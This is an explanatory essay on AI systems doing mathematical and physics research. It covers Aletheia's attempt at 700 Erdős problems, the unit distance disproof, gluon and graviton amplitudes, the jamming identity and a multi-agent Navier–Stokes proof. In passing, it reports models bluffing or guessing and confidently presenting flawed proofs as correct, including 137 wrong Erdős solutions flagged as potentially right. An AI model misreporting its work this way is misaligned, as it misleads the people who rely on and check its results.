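### Aletheia and the 700 problems

Stories of solved problems don't reveal how often the models fail. To find out, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia works entirely in prose, unlike AlphaProof, and uses Gemini Deep Think, a model that explores several ideas in parallel. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe a loop with three parts:

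1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier reads the solution and either approves it or finds fault.
3. A reviser repairs the solution, and the verifier looks again.

The loop ends when the verifier approves or when the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts. The team keeps the verifier separate because they found that a model can spot flaws in a finished answer that it overlooked while writing it. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of thought may make its conclusion seem better supported than it is.

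Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the 700 problems. Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas cut these to 27, and specialists then examined the remainder closely. The final verdicts were:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia offered no potentially correct solution | 488 |
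| The solution was fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| The graders could not decide, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| The solution was valid but did not answer the question Erdős intended | 50 |
| The solution was right, but one already existed in print | 9 |
| The solution was right and apparently new | 4 |

In five of the nine known cases, Aletheia found the published solution. In the other four, it wrote its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. The team checked the logs and saw no sign of copying, but they can't rule out that the model learned the earlier proofs in training.

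Two of the four new results answer only part of a problem. In the team's judgment, none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises. The best is the solution to problem 1051, which people and AI later generalized in a paper. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof of 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth did not, because it called an important deduction "standard" without justifying it. The graders never agreed, and the team published the proof from another run instead.

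Most of the 50 misdirected solutions came from ambiguous terms, since nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses. Some came from faulty problem statements. For problem 75, the site had accurately copied a mistake in Erdős's own wording. A Lean proof of the faulty statement would not have solved the intended problem either.

The experts' hardest task was finding out whether a correct solution was new. The count of new results was once as high as nine and fell as people found earlier papers. Jiang and colleagues still count five as new and eight as already known. They also warn against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include cases where Aletheia only found an existing paper, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. The rate of apparently new results is 4 in 700, or about 0.6%, and the team expects that people may have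 found some of these before without bothering to publish them.

### What the verifier added

Aletheia scored 95.1% on the 30 hardest olympiad-style problems in IMO-ProofBench, higher than Deep Think with the same base model at every amount of computation tested. It declined to answer one problem and scored 98.3% on the other 29. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right. Extra computation helped Deep Think on these exercises too, but its accuracy was significantly lower than on olympiad problems.

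The team also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had got right, and it solved 8, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. On the prompts behind five research papers, with similar computation, Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three (one with a weaker bound) and failed on the decisive prompts for the other two. These comparisons favor Aletheia because the team chose problems on which it had succeeded, which excludes any that only Deep Think could solve. They also test the whole agent, so they don't isolate the verifier's contribution.

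The verifier looks much weaker on the 700 problems than in the olympiad test. On 137 of them, almost one in five, Aletheia offered a flawed solution as potentially correct. Its base model was older than the one in the olympiad test, which may explain part of the gap. But repeating the loop until the verifier approves a solution also gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of bad solutions, independently each time. After ten bad attempts, the chance that it has approved at least one is about 40%. The loop will usually produce a correct solution to an olympiad problem before the verifier makes such a mistake, but it may never produce one for a hard open problem.

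Aletheia judges and rewrites whole solutions, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, so its outer loop isn't a tree search over steps. Feng and colleagues say little about how Google trained the model inside it. They write that the newer version of Deep Think came from the methods behind its 2025 Olympiad model and "a suite of novel technical improvements", but this description doesn't establish whether Google used process supervision.

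### Tests designed to exclude known answers

Eleven mathematicians started the First Proof project, which uses unposted research problems, to remove the doubt about whether AI systems were reusing old solutions. They published the first ten questions in early February in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) and kept the proofs encrypted until February 13.

Even this precaution didn't fully work, because Martin Hairer, one of the eleven, had overlooked a partial proof of his problem on an archived version of his own website. The organizers also received a large number of claimed solutions from people who couldn't judge whether they were correct. Lauren Williams, another of the eleven, told Scientific American that a model will produce a confident solution 90 percent of the time. The mathematician Daniel Litt looked at many of the claimed solutions and found most of them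 wrong, though he thought a few might be correct.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving six of the ten. The organizers did not grade the first round or set rules about human help, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains, so that round can't support a reliable comparison between systems. In the second round, they tested four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and harnesses from three academic teams. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems in that round.

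The research group Epoch AI rates each unsolved problem in its FrontierMath collection on a scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". A model can't have memorized the answer to such a problem, but people can still supply much of the solution. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* at first credited AI only with results that it had obtained entirely on its own, and credited people with the rest. In September 2026 Epoch added the label "human + AI", because people were directing models through many rounds to results that they would probably not have reached alone.

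Epoch also sells access to the verifiers for these problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A developer with a verifier can test many candidate solutions privately, so the number of failed attempts behind a success matters here too. Epoch has since turned the Erdős problems into a benchmark as well, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents the benchmark as a more rigorous version of the informal test that Bloom's list had become.

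### The unit distance conjecture

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a much more significant result. It concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points in an equilateral triangle with side 1 give three pairs. Four points give at most five, when two such triangles share a side. A unit square gives only four. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbors one unit away, so there are about 2n pairs.

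Erdős improved on this by changing the scale. In the same grid, each point has 12 others at distance 5, reached by going 5 steps along a row or column, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances and gives almost 6n pairs. Better choices of scale give n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so this is only slightly faster than linear growth. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. The best upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

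The OpenAI model found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ greater than zero. This disproves the conjecture. The construction starts from the fact that grid points correspond to complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. Among these numbers, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5,

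which has length exactly 1. Adding it to any point therefore gives another point one unit away. Other primes that factor in this way supply more such moves, and so do their combinations.

Erdős's construction stays in this number system and uses more and more primes. The model instead fixed a set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which each of these primes has more factors. The numbers in such a system form a lattice, a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, and the model's construction projects part of that lattice onto the plane.

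The construction works because the number of points and the number of unit moves from each point both grow exponentially. Suppose each enlargement of the number system multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit moves by 2. After f enlargements there are n = 1,000^f points, and each has about 2^f partners, or about n^0.1. The number of pairs at unit distance then grows like n^1.1. The real exponent exceeds 1 by far less than 0.1, but any fixed amount above 1 is enough.

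This could fail if the lattice becomes too sparse as the number system grows, or because some combinations of prime factors don't correspond to actual numbers. The proof deals with both problems using existing ideas from number theory. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number systems that stay dense enough, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes factor as required throughout a tower. To deal with the combinations that don't correspond to numbers, the proof sorts all the combinations into a limited number of classes, so at least one class must contain many of them. Any two in the same class differ by an actual number. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument for another purpose. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces these sources and identifies the unlimited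 growth of the number system as a new ingredient.

The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues yields a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened each step and raised δ to 0.014. The true exponent therefore lies between 1.014 and 1.333.

### What people supplied, and how new the idea was

OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and gave them to the model. Sawin reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Sellke and Sawhney, both at OpenAI by then, verified the proof. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Outside mathematicians checked the argument fairly quickly, because a complete version fits in a few pages, and simplified it considerably. Sawin, for example,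 saw that a single prime is enough where the model had used many.

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model and says that no scaffold searched through proof strategies. The search took place inside the model's chain of thought. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, read that chain and found that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample, moved quickly through ideas from many fields, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. This is good evidence that the model explored within a single chain of thought, but it provides no evidence for an external tree search. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained the model or how many of the other problems in the collection the model failed to solve.

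All nine praised the proof, but they differed over how inventive it was. Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Yet he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, and he suspects that this one needs only a few, such as "look for a counterexample" and "try number systems of increasing degree".

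Gowers's measure is closely related to search, because trying all 2^k possibilities can replace a hint of k bits. Replacing ten bits of hints takes about a thousand attempts, and replacing 40 bits takes about a trillion. If Gowers is right, the model succeeded where a broad and sustained search could succeed, and it may still be unable to find proofs that need long hints, though he doesn't expect that limit to last.

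Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts with the right mix of knowledge would have found the counterexample if they had tried for as long as they spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in Erdős's construction as a starting point, and good knowledge of a distant part of number theory.

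Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow but found the idea daunting, since such attempts often fail after a lot of work. Sawin explains that the route looked unpromising because taking more and more points from any fixed larger number system gives essentially Erdős's old bound again. The advantage appears only when the system keeps growing too. A tree search that scored partial ideas by their immediate improvement would probably have pruned this idea.

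Wood also objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite the closely related earlier work. If a person omitted it, we would assume they didn't know it, but a language model has in some sense seen all of it. The combination still appears to be new, and other mathematicians soon built on it. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the question for whole numbers remains open.

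## Gluon amplitudes and jamming: results in theoretical physics

In 2026 language models helped theoretical physicists derive new results about the scattering of elementary particles and the packing of spheres. A proof settles a question in pure mathematics, such as an Erdős problem, but a proof in theoretical physics doesn't show whether the equations describe nature.

The first result, in February, was about how gluons scatter. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that a quantity many physicists had presumed to be zero can be nonzero under special conditions. They also gave a short formula for it, which one AI model had guessed and another had proved.

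### Why the amplitude seemed to vanish

A scattering amplitude is a complex number that quantum theory assigns to a collision with given incoming and outgoing particles. The square of its size gives the probability of that outcome. Physicists calculate amplitudes by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which shows one way the collision can happen. "Tree level" means keeping only the diagrams without closed loops. These diagrams usually contribute the largest part of the amplitude. Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion, and a gluon's helicity is either plus or minus.

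In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for the amplitude of collisions with two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. With only one minus gluon, a standard argument shows that the amplitude is zero. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarization vector. Since the amplitude is a number, every polarization vector has to multiply another vector, either a second polarization vector or a momentum. Physicists have some freedom in how they write polarization vectors, and with only one minus gluon they can make the product of any two of them zero. A nonzero term would then need a momentum for each polarization vector, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta. At least two polarization vectors must therefore multiply each other in every term, so every term is zero.

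The argument doesn't apply at some momenta. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two parts, λ and λ̃, with two components each. The convenient choice of polarization vectors requires dividing by ⟨1a⟩, which is zero when the λ parts of the minus gluon (1) and a plus gluon (a) are proportional.

In ordinary spacetime, if the λ parts of two gluons are proportional, so are the λ̃ parts, and the gluons travel in the same direction. The two parts are independent only if the momenta are complex numbers or the spacetime is "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space. In either case, all the λ parts can be proportional while the λ̃ parts differ. Guevara and colleagues call this the half-collinear regime. No experiment can produce it, but physicists often calculate in such settings because a theory's structure is easier to see there.

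The textbook result is therefore still right for ordinary momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives it again for more than three particles and mentions the half-collinear case as the exception. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero at these momenta, and Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, comments in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) that he first ran into such processes about fifteen years ago. They did not know what the amplitude is for an arbitrary number of gluons, or whether it has a simple form.

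### From 32 terms to a product

Physicists supplied the problem and the belief that the amplitude could exist. Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara had worked on it for some time, and Guevara had derived a very complicated expression. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which "just fumbled". Strominger later chose the problem for a visit to OpenAI, where his former student Alex Lupsasca works, because the three had not solved it together but it was easy to state precisely.

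The physicists calculated the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons, where it already has 32 terms. In the half-collinear regime each gluon has two remaining numbers, ω and z, and apart from some standard factors the amplitude depends only on signs:

s_ij = the sign of ω_i ω_j (z_i − z_j).

For four gluons it is ½(s₁₂s₃₄ + s₂₃s₄₁). GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which a single minus gluon decays into plus gluons, so that ω₁ is negative and every other ω is positive. The four-gluon expression then becomes

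¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁).

This differs from the original by ¼(s₁₂ − s₂₃)(s₃₄ − s₄₁). In a decay, conservation of momentum makes z₁ a weighted average of the other z's, and one of the two differences is then always zero. The expressions for three, five and six gluons also turned into products, and GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that for n gluons the amplitude is the product of

½(s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2…m})

over all m from 2 to n − 1, where s_{1,2…m} compares gluon 1 with gluons 2 to m combined. Every factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too. With four gluons, and the same ω for the three outgoing ones, it can take all three values:

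| z₂, z₃, z₄ | z₁ (their average) | First factor | Second factor | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1.5 | 1.83 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2.5 | 2.17 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The formula fit every case up to n = 6, but that did not guarantee it would hold for larger n. An internal OpenAI model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it for every n.

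The proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. The recursion sums over every way to divide the list of outgoing gluons into groups of neighbors, and five gluons can be divided in 16 ways. A group of two or more can contribute only if, wherever we cut it in two, z changes in one direction between the gluons next to the cut and in the opposite direction between the averages of the two sides. In a group of two, the two changes are equal, so the condition fails. An identity about weighted averages shows that it also fails for at least one cut in every larger group. This leaves only the division in which each gluon stands alone, and rewriting its term gives the conjectured product.

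OpenAI describes the internal model as a "scaffolded version" of GPT-5.2 but doesn't explain what the scaffold did, how it trained the model, or whether other runs failed. The 12 hours are good evidence that long reasoning at test time helped, but we can't tell from them whether the system searched a tree of alternatives or whether process supervision had taught it to reason.

### The checks

The authors spent a week working through the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion, and also tested it against properties that any correct amplitude of this kind must have:

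| Test | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Weinberg's soft theorem | As one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon |
| Cyclicity | Moving the first gluon to the end of the list changes nothing |
| U(1) decoupling | Adding the amplitudes with one gluon in each possible position gives zero |
| Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Certain other sums over orderings of the gluons also give zero |

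The four-gluon formula satisfies the soft theorem. As gluon 4's energy goes to zero, the amplitude must become ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) times the three-gluon amplitude, which is ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃), and the formula is exactly this product. A version with s₁₄ instead of s₄₁ would fail this test.

Physicists can apply tests like these to each intermediate result without knowing the right answer. If the five-gluon formula fails to reduce to the four-gluon one, at least one of the two is wrong, and there is no sound basis for extending the pattern to six. The tests check intermediate steps as a process reward model does, but far more reliably, though a wrong formula can still pass. Here the proof rules that out, provided it has no error. The reported checks don't include a proof checker such as Lean, so confidence in the proof rests on the authors' reading of it and on its agreement with the recursion.

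### Gravitons

Less than three weeks later, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) explains that the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes in gravity. The model found them and wrote a first draft of the new paper. OpenAI published this initial exchange.

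With five gravitons, the general expression has 44 terms. In a restricted region it shrinks to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43],

where [ij] is ω_i ω_j (z_i − z_j), the number whose sign appears in the gluon formula. Multiplying out gives six products. Each of them links graviton 1 to a later graviton, 2 to a later one and 3 to 4, which connects all four without a closed loop. Mathematicians call such a network a tree, and the directed matrix-tree theorem converts a sum over trees into a single determinant. Using this theorem was GPT-5.2 Pro's idea, and OpenAI calls it "beautiful and surprising".

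The paper derives the formula in two ways. The first starts from the amplitude for three gravitons and adds more gravitons one at a time, using an infinite-dimensional symmetry that Roger Penrose discovered in classical gravity. This requires assuming that the symmetry acts on these amplitudes as it does on better-known ones, and that the amplitudes vary smoothly within the region. The second uses a recursion equivalent to adding up Feynman diagrams and doesn't need those assumptions. The agreement between the two derivations is also evidence that the assumptions hold in this region.

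The extension was an easier test than the original problem because the model had a closely related solution to work from. OpenAI reports that much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing, rather than finding conjectures.

### How physicists judged the amplitude results

Both results may help with a puzzle about simplified versions of the two theories, called self-dual Yang–Mills theory and self-dual gravity. Their classical equations have a rich variety of solutions, and the tree amplitudes should contain the same information. But physicists had thought that only the amplitudes for three or fewer particles were nonzero, which seems too few to describe all those solutions. The new amplitudes could supply the missing information. Guevara and colleagues say only that the new amplitudes "potentially" resolve the puzzle for gluons,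 and that the role of these amplitudes in the full theory remains to be understood.

Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the gluon paper "journal-level research". Arkani-Hamed was glad to see such simple expressions, but added that he had long thought computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and that this example was especially well suited to AI. OpenAI published both comments with its announcement, so they aren't a random sample of opinion. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup from a competitor, also accepts that the result is new and asks how far the method generalizes. The graviton paper shows that the method extends to at least one neighboring problem.

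Lupsasca called the gluon result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger was more restrained about the physics and expected the details to interest specialists in one subfield. He didn't know whether the team would have solved the problem without AI, and said they might have found a trick the next day or never found one.

### A decade-old relation in the theory of jamming

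If we keep adding frictionless, floating balls to a box, or inflate those already there, they eventually reach a density at which every ball is stuck between its neighbors. When this happens quickly, the balls don't have time to form a regular crystal and instead lock into a disordered arrangement, a process physicists call jamming.

In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues published a theory of jamming for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where an exact solution is possible. The theory contains three exponents, a, b and c, which control how common very small gaps and very weak forces are in a jammed packing. Numerical solutions gave a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787. The sum a + b came out as 1 however precisely the team calculated it, but they could not prove that it was exactly 1.

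The relation mattered because Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had approached jamming from a different direction, by assuming that a jammed packing is on the edge of mechanical instability. They predicted that

α = 1/(2 + θ),

where the density of pairs with a small gap h between them grows like h^(−α) as h shrinks, and the probability of a weak force f falls like f^θ. The 2014 theory gives θ = 0.42311, for which Wyart's formula predicts α = 0.41269. That is also the value of α in the 2014 theory. The two theories agree exactly if a + b = 1, so a proof would show that they lead to the same exponents.

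Parisi and Zamponi (2026) give the proof in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* and describe how they got it. Parisi suggested asking Claude. They first had it study the equations numerically and write a program to test the identity to high precision, and asked for a proof only near the end. The conversation contains 40 prompts, including those for the numerical work. They write that Claude Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself", with minimal supervision.

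The proof is short enough to outline. The theory contains a positive function p(t), which satisfies a linear differential equation, and a function f(t) that goes from 1 to 0 as t increases. Multiplying the equation for p by another function ξ(t) and integrating over all t produces an identity, and a different ξ produces a different identity. The crucial choice is ξ = f(1 − f). Many terms cancel, leaving

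c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

where

- D = ∫ p (f′)² dt,
- N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt,
- K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt.

The 2014 theory already contained the condition D = 2N, which means that the jammed state is only just stable. The left side is therefore zero, so (1 − a − b)K is also zero. If f always lies between 0 and 1, then K is positive, so a + b must equal 1.

Proving that f stays between 0 and 1 takes more work, because its equation also has solutions that dip below zero. The proof uses an earlier stage of the theory, where a two-variable version of f, called F, starts as 0 or 1 everywhere. F then follows an equation that biologists use for a population that spreads and grows up to a limit. Where F equals 1, the growth term, which is proportional to F(1 − F), is zero, and spreading can only lower a peak, so F can't rise above 1. By a similar argument, it can't fall below 0.

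Accounts of Claude's errors differ in tone. Parisi and Zamponi mention "some inconsistencies in an early version", which Claude corrected after they pointed them out. They also used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to refine minor steps, edited Claude's draft, and cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* calls the errors minor. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports many errors and quotes a statement that the proof needed several rounds of verification and revision by the authors. Parisi and Zamponi have published the full conversation, which shows how much they had to steer Claude. OpenAI has released much less about the 12-hour gluon proof.

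It is a proof by the standards of physics. Parisi and Zamponi take for granted that the full solution of the 2014 equations exists, is unique, and behaves near jamming as the theory assumes. Numerical work supports these assumptions, but nobody has proved them for hard spheres. By the standards of mathematics, the result is therefore conditional: a + b = 1 follows if the assumptions hold.

The two physicists hadn't tried this route because they expected a deep, hidden relationship between the functions in the theory. In Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math*, Zamponi says that a pure mathematician who works on such equations full time might have spotted the solution. Mathematicians said something similar about the unit distance proof, where the model also drew on wide knowledge and tried a route that experts had neglected. The problem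 also suited a language model because it had a precise conjecture, and a numerical solution lets anyone test a proposed identity before trying to prove it. On his next problem, about spheres placed one at a time at random positions, Zamponi finds that AI greatly speeds up the programming, but he has had to supply most of the ideas.

### Consequences of a theory and evidence for it

Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, argues that mathematics suits language models because it doesn't require them to perceive the world, measure anything or test a prediction by experiment. The same is true of the gluon, graviton and jamming results, which each began with equations people had already written down and took only algebra and numerical calculation to check.

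Such checks can't show that the equations describe nature. Self-dual gravity has a powerful symmetry and exact formulas, but physicists study it as a simplified model, not as the theory of gravity in our universe. By contrast, Guevara and colleagues note that the predictions of the Standard Model of particle physics match experiment to as many as 14 decimal places, an agreement that took over half a century of analytic and numerical work. AI might have shortened the calculations, but someone would still have had to make the measurements.

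The jamming proof concerns spheres in infinitely many dimensions. The exponents seem to be nearly the same in packings of lower dimension, but physicists know this from studying those packings, and the proof doesn't imply it. If three-dimensional packings had turned out to have different exponents, a + b = 1 would still follow from the 2014 equations, but those equations would be a poor description of tennis balls in a box.

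None of these results is evidence that AI can propose a successful new theory. The closest is GPT-5.2 Pro's conjecture about gluons, but it was a guess about what an accepted theory implies, so a proof could confirm it. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI released further results for physics problems on October 27. More solved problems would strengthen the case that AI can work out what theories imply, but showing that a new theory is better requires new predictions and observations.

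Training a model to propose theories would also be harder. A program can compare a derived formula with a numerical value in seconds, while testing a new theory may require an experiment that takes years or an instrument that doesn't exist. If two theories agree on every measurement so far, a training program can't use the existing data to decide which one to reward. Consistency checks would eliminate many bad proposals, but they wouldn't rule out theories that are consistent and false.

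The most famous open problem about gluons, the Yang–Mills problem, requires a proof rather than an observation. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. A solution must construct the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory rigorously in four-dimensional spacetime and prove that it has a mass gap, which means that every state other than empty space has more energy than empty space by at least a fixed positive amount. Yam News reported in November 2026 that the mass gap part was still open, so the full problem was unsolved whether or not the construction was complete.

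The new gluon formula doesn't obviously bring a solution to the mass gap problem closer. Feynman diagrams expand a theory in powers of the strength g of the force, and tree diagrams are only the beginning of that expansion. Physicists expect the mass gap to depend on g roughly like e^(−1/g²). Every coefficient in that function's expansion in powers of g is zero, so adding more diagrams would never reveal the gap. Physicists already use the theory with confidence because it agrees with experiments and large computer simulations, so a proof would mainly show that its mathematics is sound. The Navier–Stokes problem is a similar question about the equations of fluid flow.

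## The Navier–Stokes problem: ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The second equation means that each parcel keeps its volume.

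The open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The term (u · ∇)u can make fast flow faster, while viscosity smooths out differences in speed. The equation du/dt = u² − 2u is a much simpler example of two opposing effects, in which u² makes u grow and −2u acts like friction. If u starts at 1, it decays towards zero, but if it starts at 3, it becomes infinite at time 0.55. The outcome is harder to predict in a real fluid, because (u · ∇)u moves energy around without creating any. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but not that they stay smooth.

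On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a singularity can form. A large group of AI agents had found the proof.

### A shrinking vortex and a smooth force

The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D require a proof that a flow can break down, and they allow an outside force as long as it is smooth. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

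When a force is allowed, the difficulty is keeping it smooth. Any flow satisfies the first equation if we define the force f as whatever is left over, but if the flow blows up, f usually does too. The proof in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals in toward a vertical axis. Fluid that moves inward spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms, and then leaves along the axis, which makes room for more. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the vortex's core has a radius proportional to τ^(1/2), a height proportional to τ^(1/2−h) and a typical speed proportional to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. With h = 0.005, this is what happens as the time left shrinks by a factor of 10,000:

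| Property of the core | Change |
|---|---|
| Radius | Falls by a factor of 100 |
| Height | Falls by a factor of about 95 |
| Speed | Rises by a factor of about 105 |
| Volume | Falls by a factor of about 950,000 |
| Kinetic energy | Falls by a factor of about 87 |

The core's volume shrinks so fast that its energy goes to zero even though its speed grows without limit. Viscosity doesn't stop the process, because the inflow speeds up at the same rate as the viscous smoothing.

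The hardest part is the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside. The forces on the fluid there don't balance, and an outside force that made up the difference would become infinite. The proof fills the ring with oscillating pulses. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, differences in speed within the vortex amplify it, and viscosity eventually damps it. The pulses' outward and spin velocities each average to zero around the ring, but their product doesn't. Fluid moving outward (+1) with extra spin (+1) gives a product of 1, and so does fluid moving inward (−1) with less spin than average (−1). Both carry angular momentum outward. The proof arranges two families of pulses so that this transport cancels the infinite part of the missing force. Further corrections remove the remaining singular terms, leaving the smooth force f.

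Water still can't move infinitely fast, because it consists of molecules, while the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale. The core's radius is roughly √(ντ), where ν is the viscosity and τ is the time left before the singularity. For water, ν is about one square millimeter per second, so the core would be a nanometer wide, the size of a few molecules, about a trillionth of a second before the singularity. The equations would no longer describe it at that scale. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* accordingly says there are no immediate practical consequences. Scientific American called the equations "fatally flawed", which is too strong, because they remain accurate at the scales engineers use. The proof also needs a force designed for the purpose, so it isn't evidence that ordinary flows come anywhere near a singularity.

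### How the agents searched

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1 its staff heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of a problem, so some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth while others tried to make them break down.

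The turning point came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further.

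A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker, publicly available model, then took 17 hours to formalize the proof and check it in Lean.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message, so they probably did most of their reasoning individually and shared only conclusions or questions. Across all the problems they wrote about 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

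This is an estimate. The internal model may cost more or less to run than GPT-6 Astra, and the figure excludes the cost of training and of the text the agents read. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Quanta Magazine that the cost was several million dollars, which is consistent with the estimate. Live Science reports that OpenAI said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, the same as Willison's figure for the whole run.

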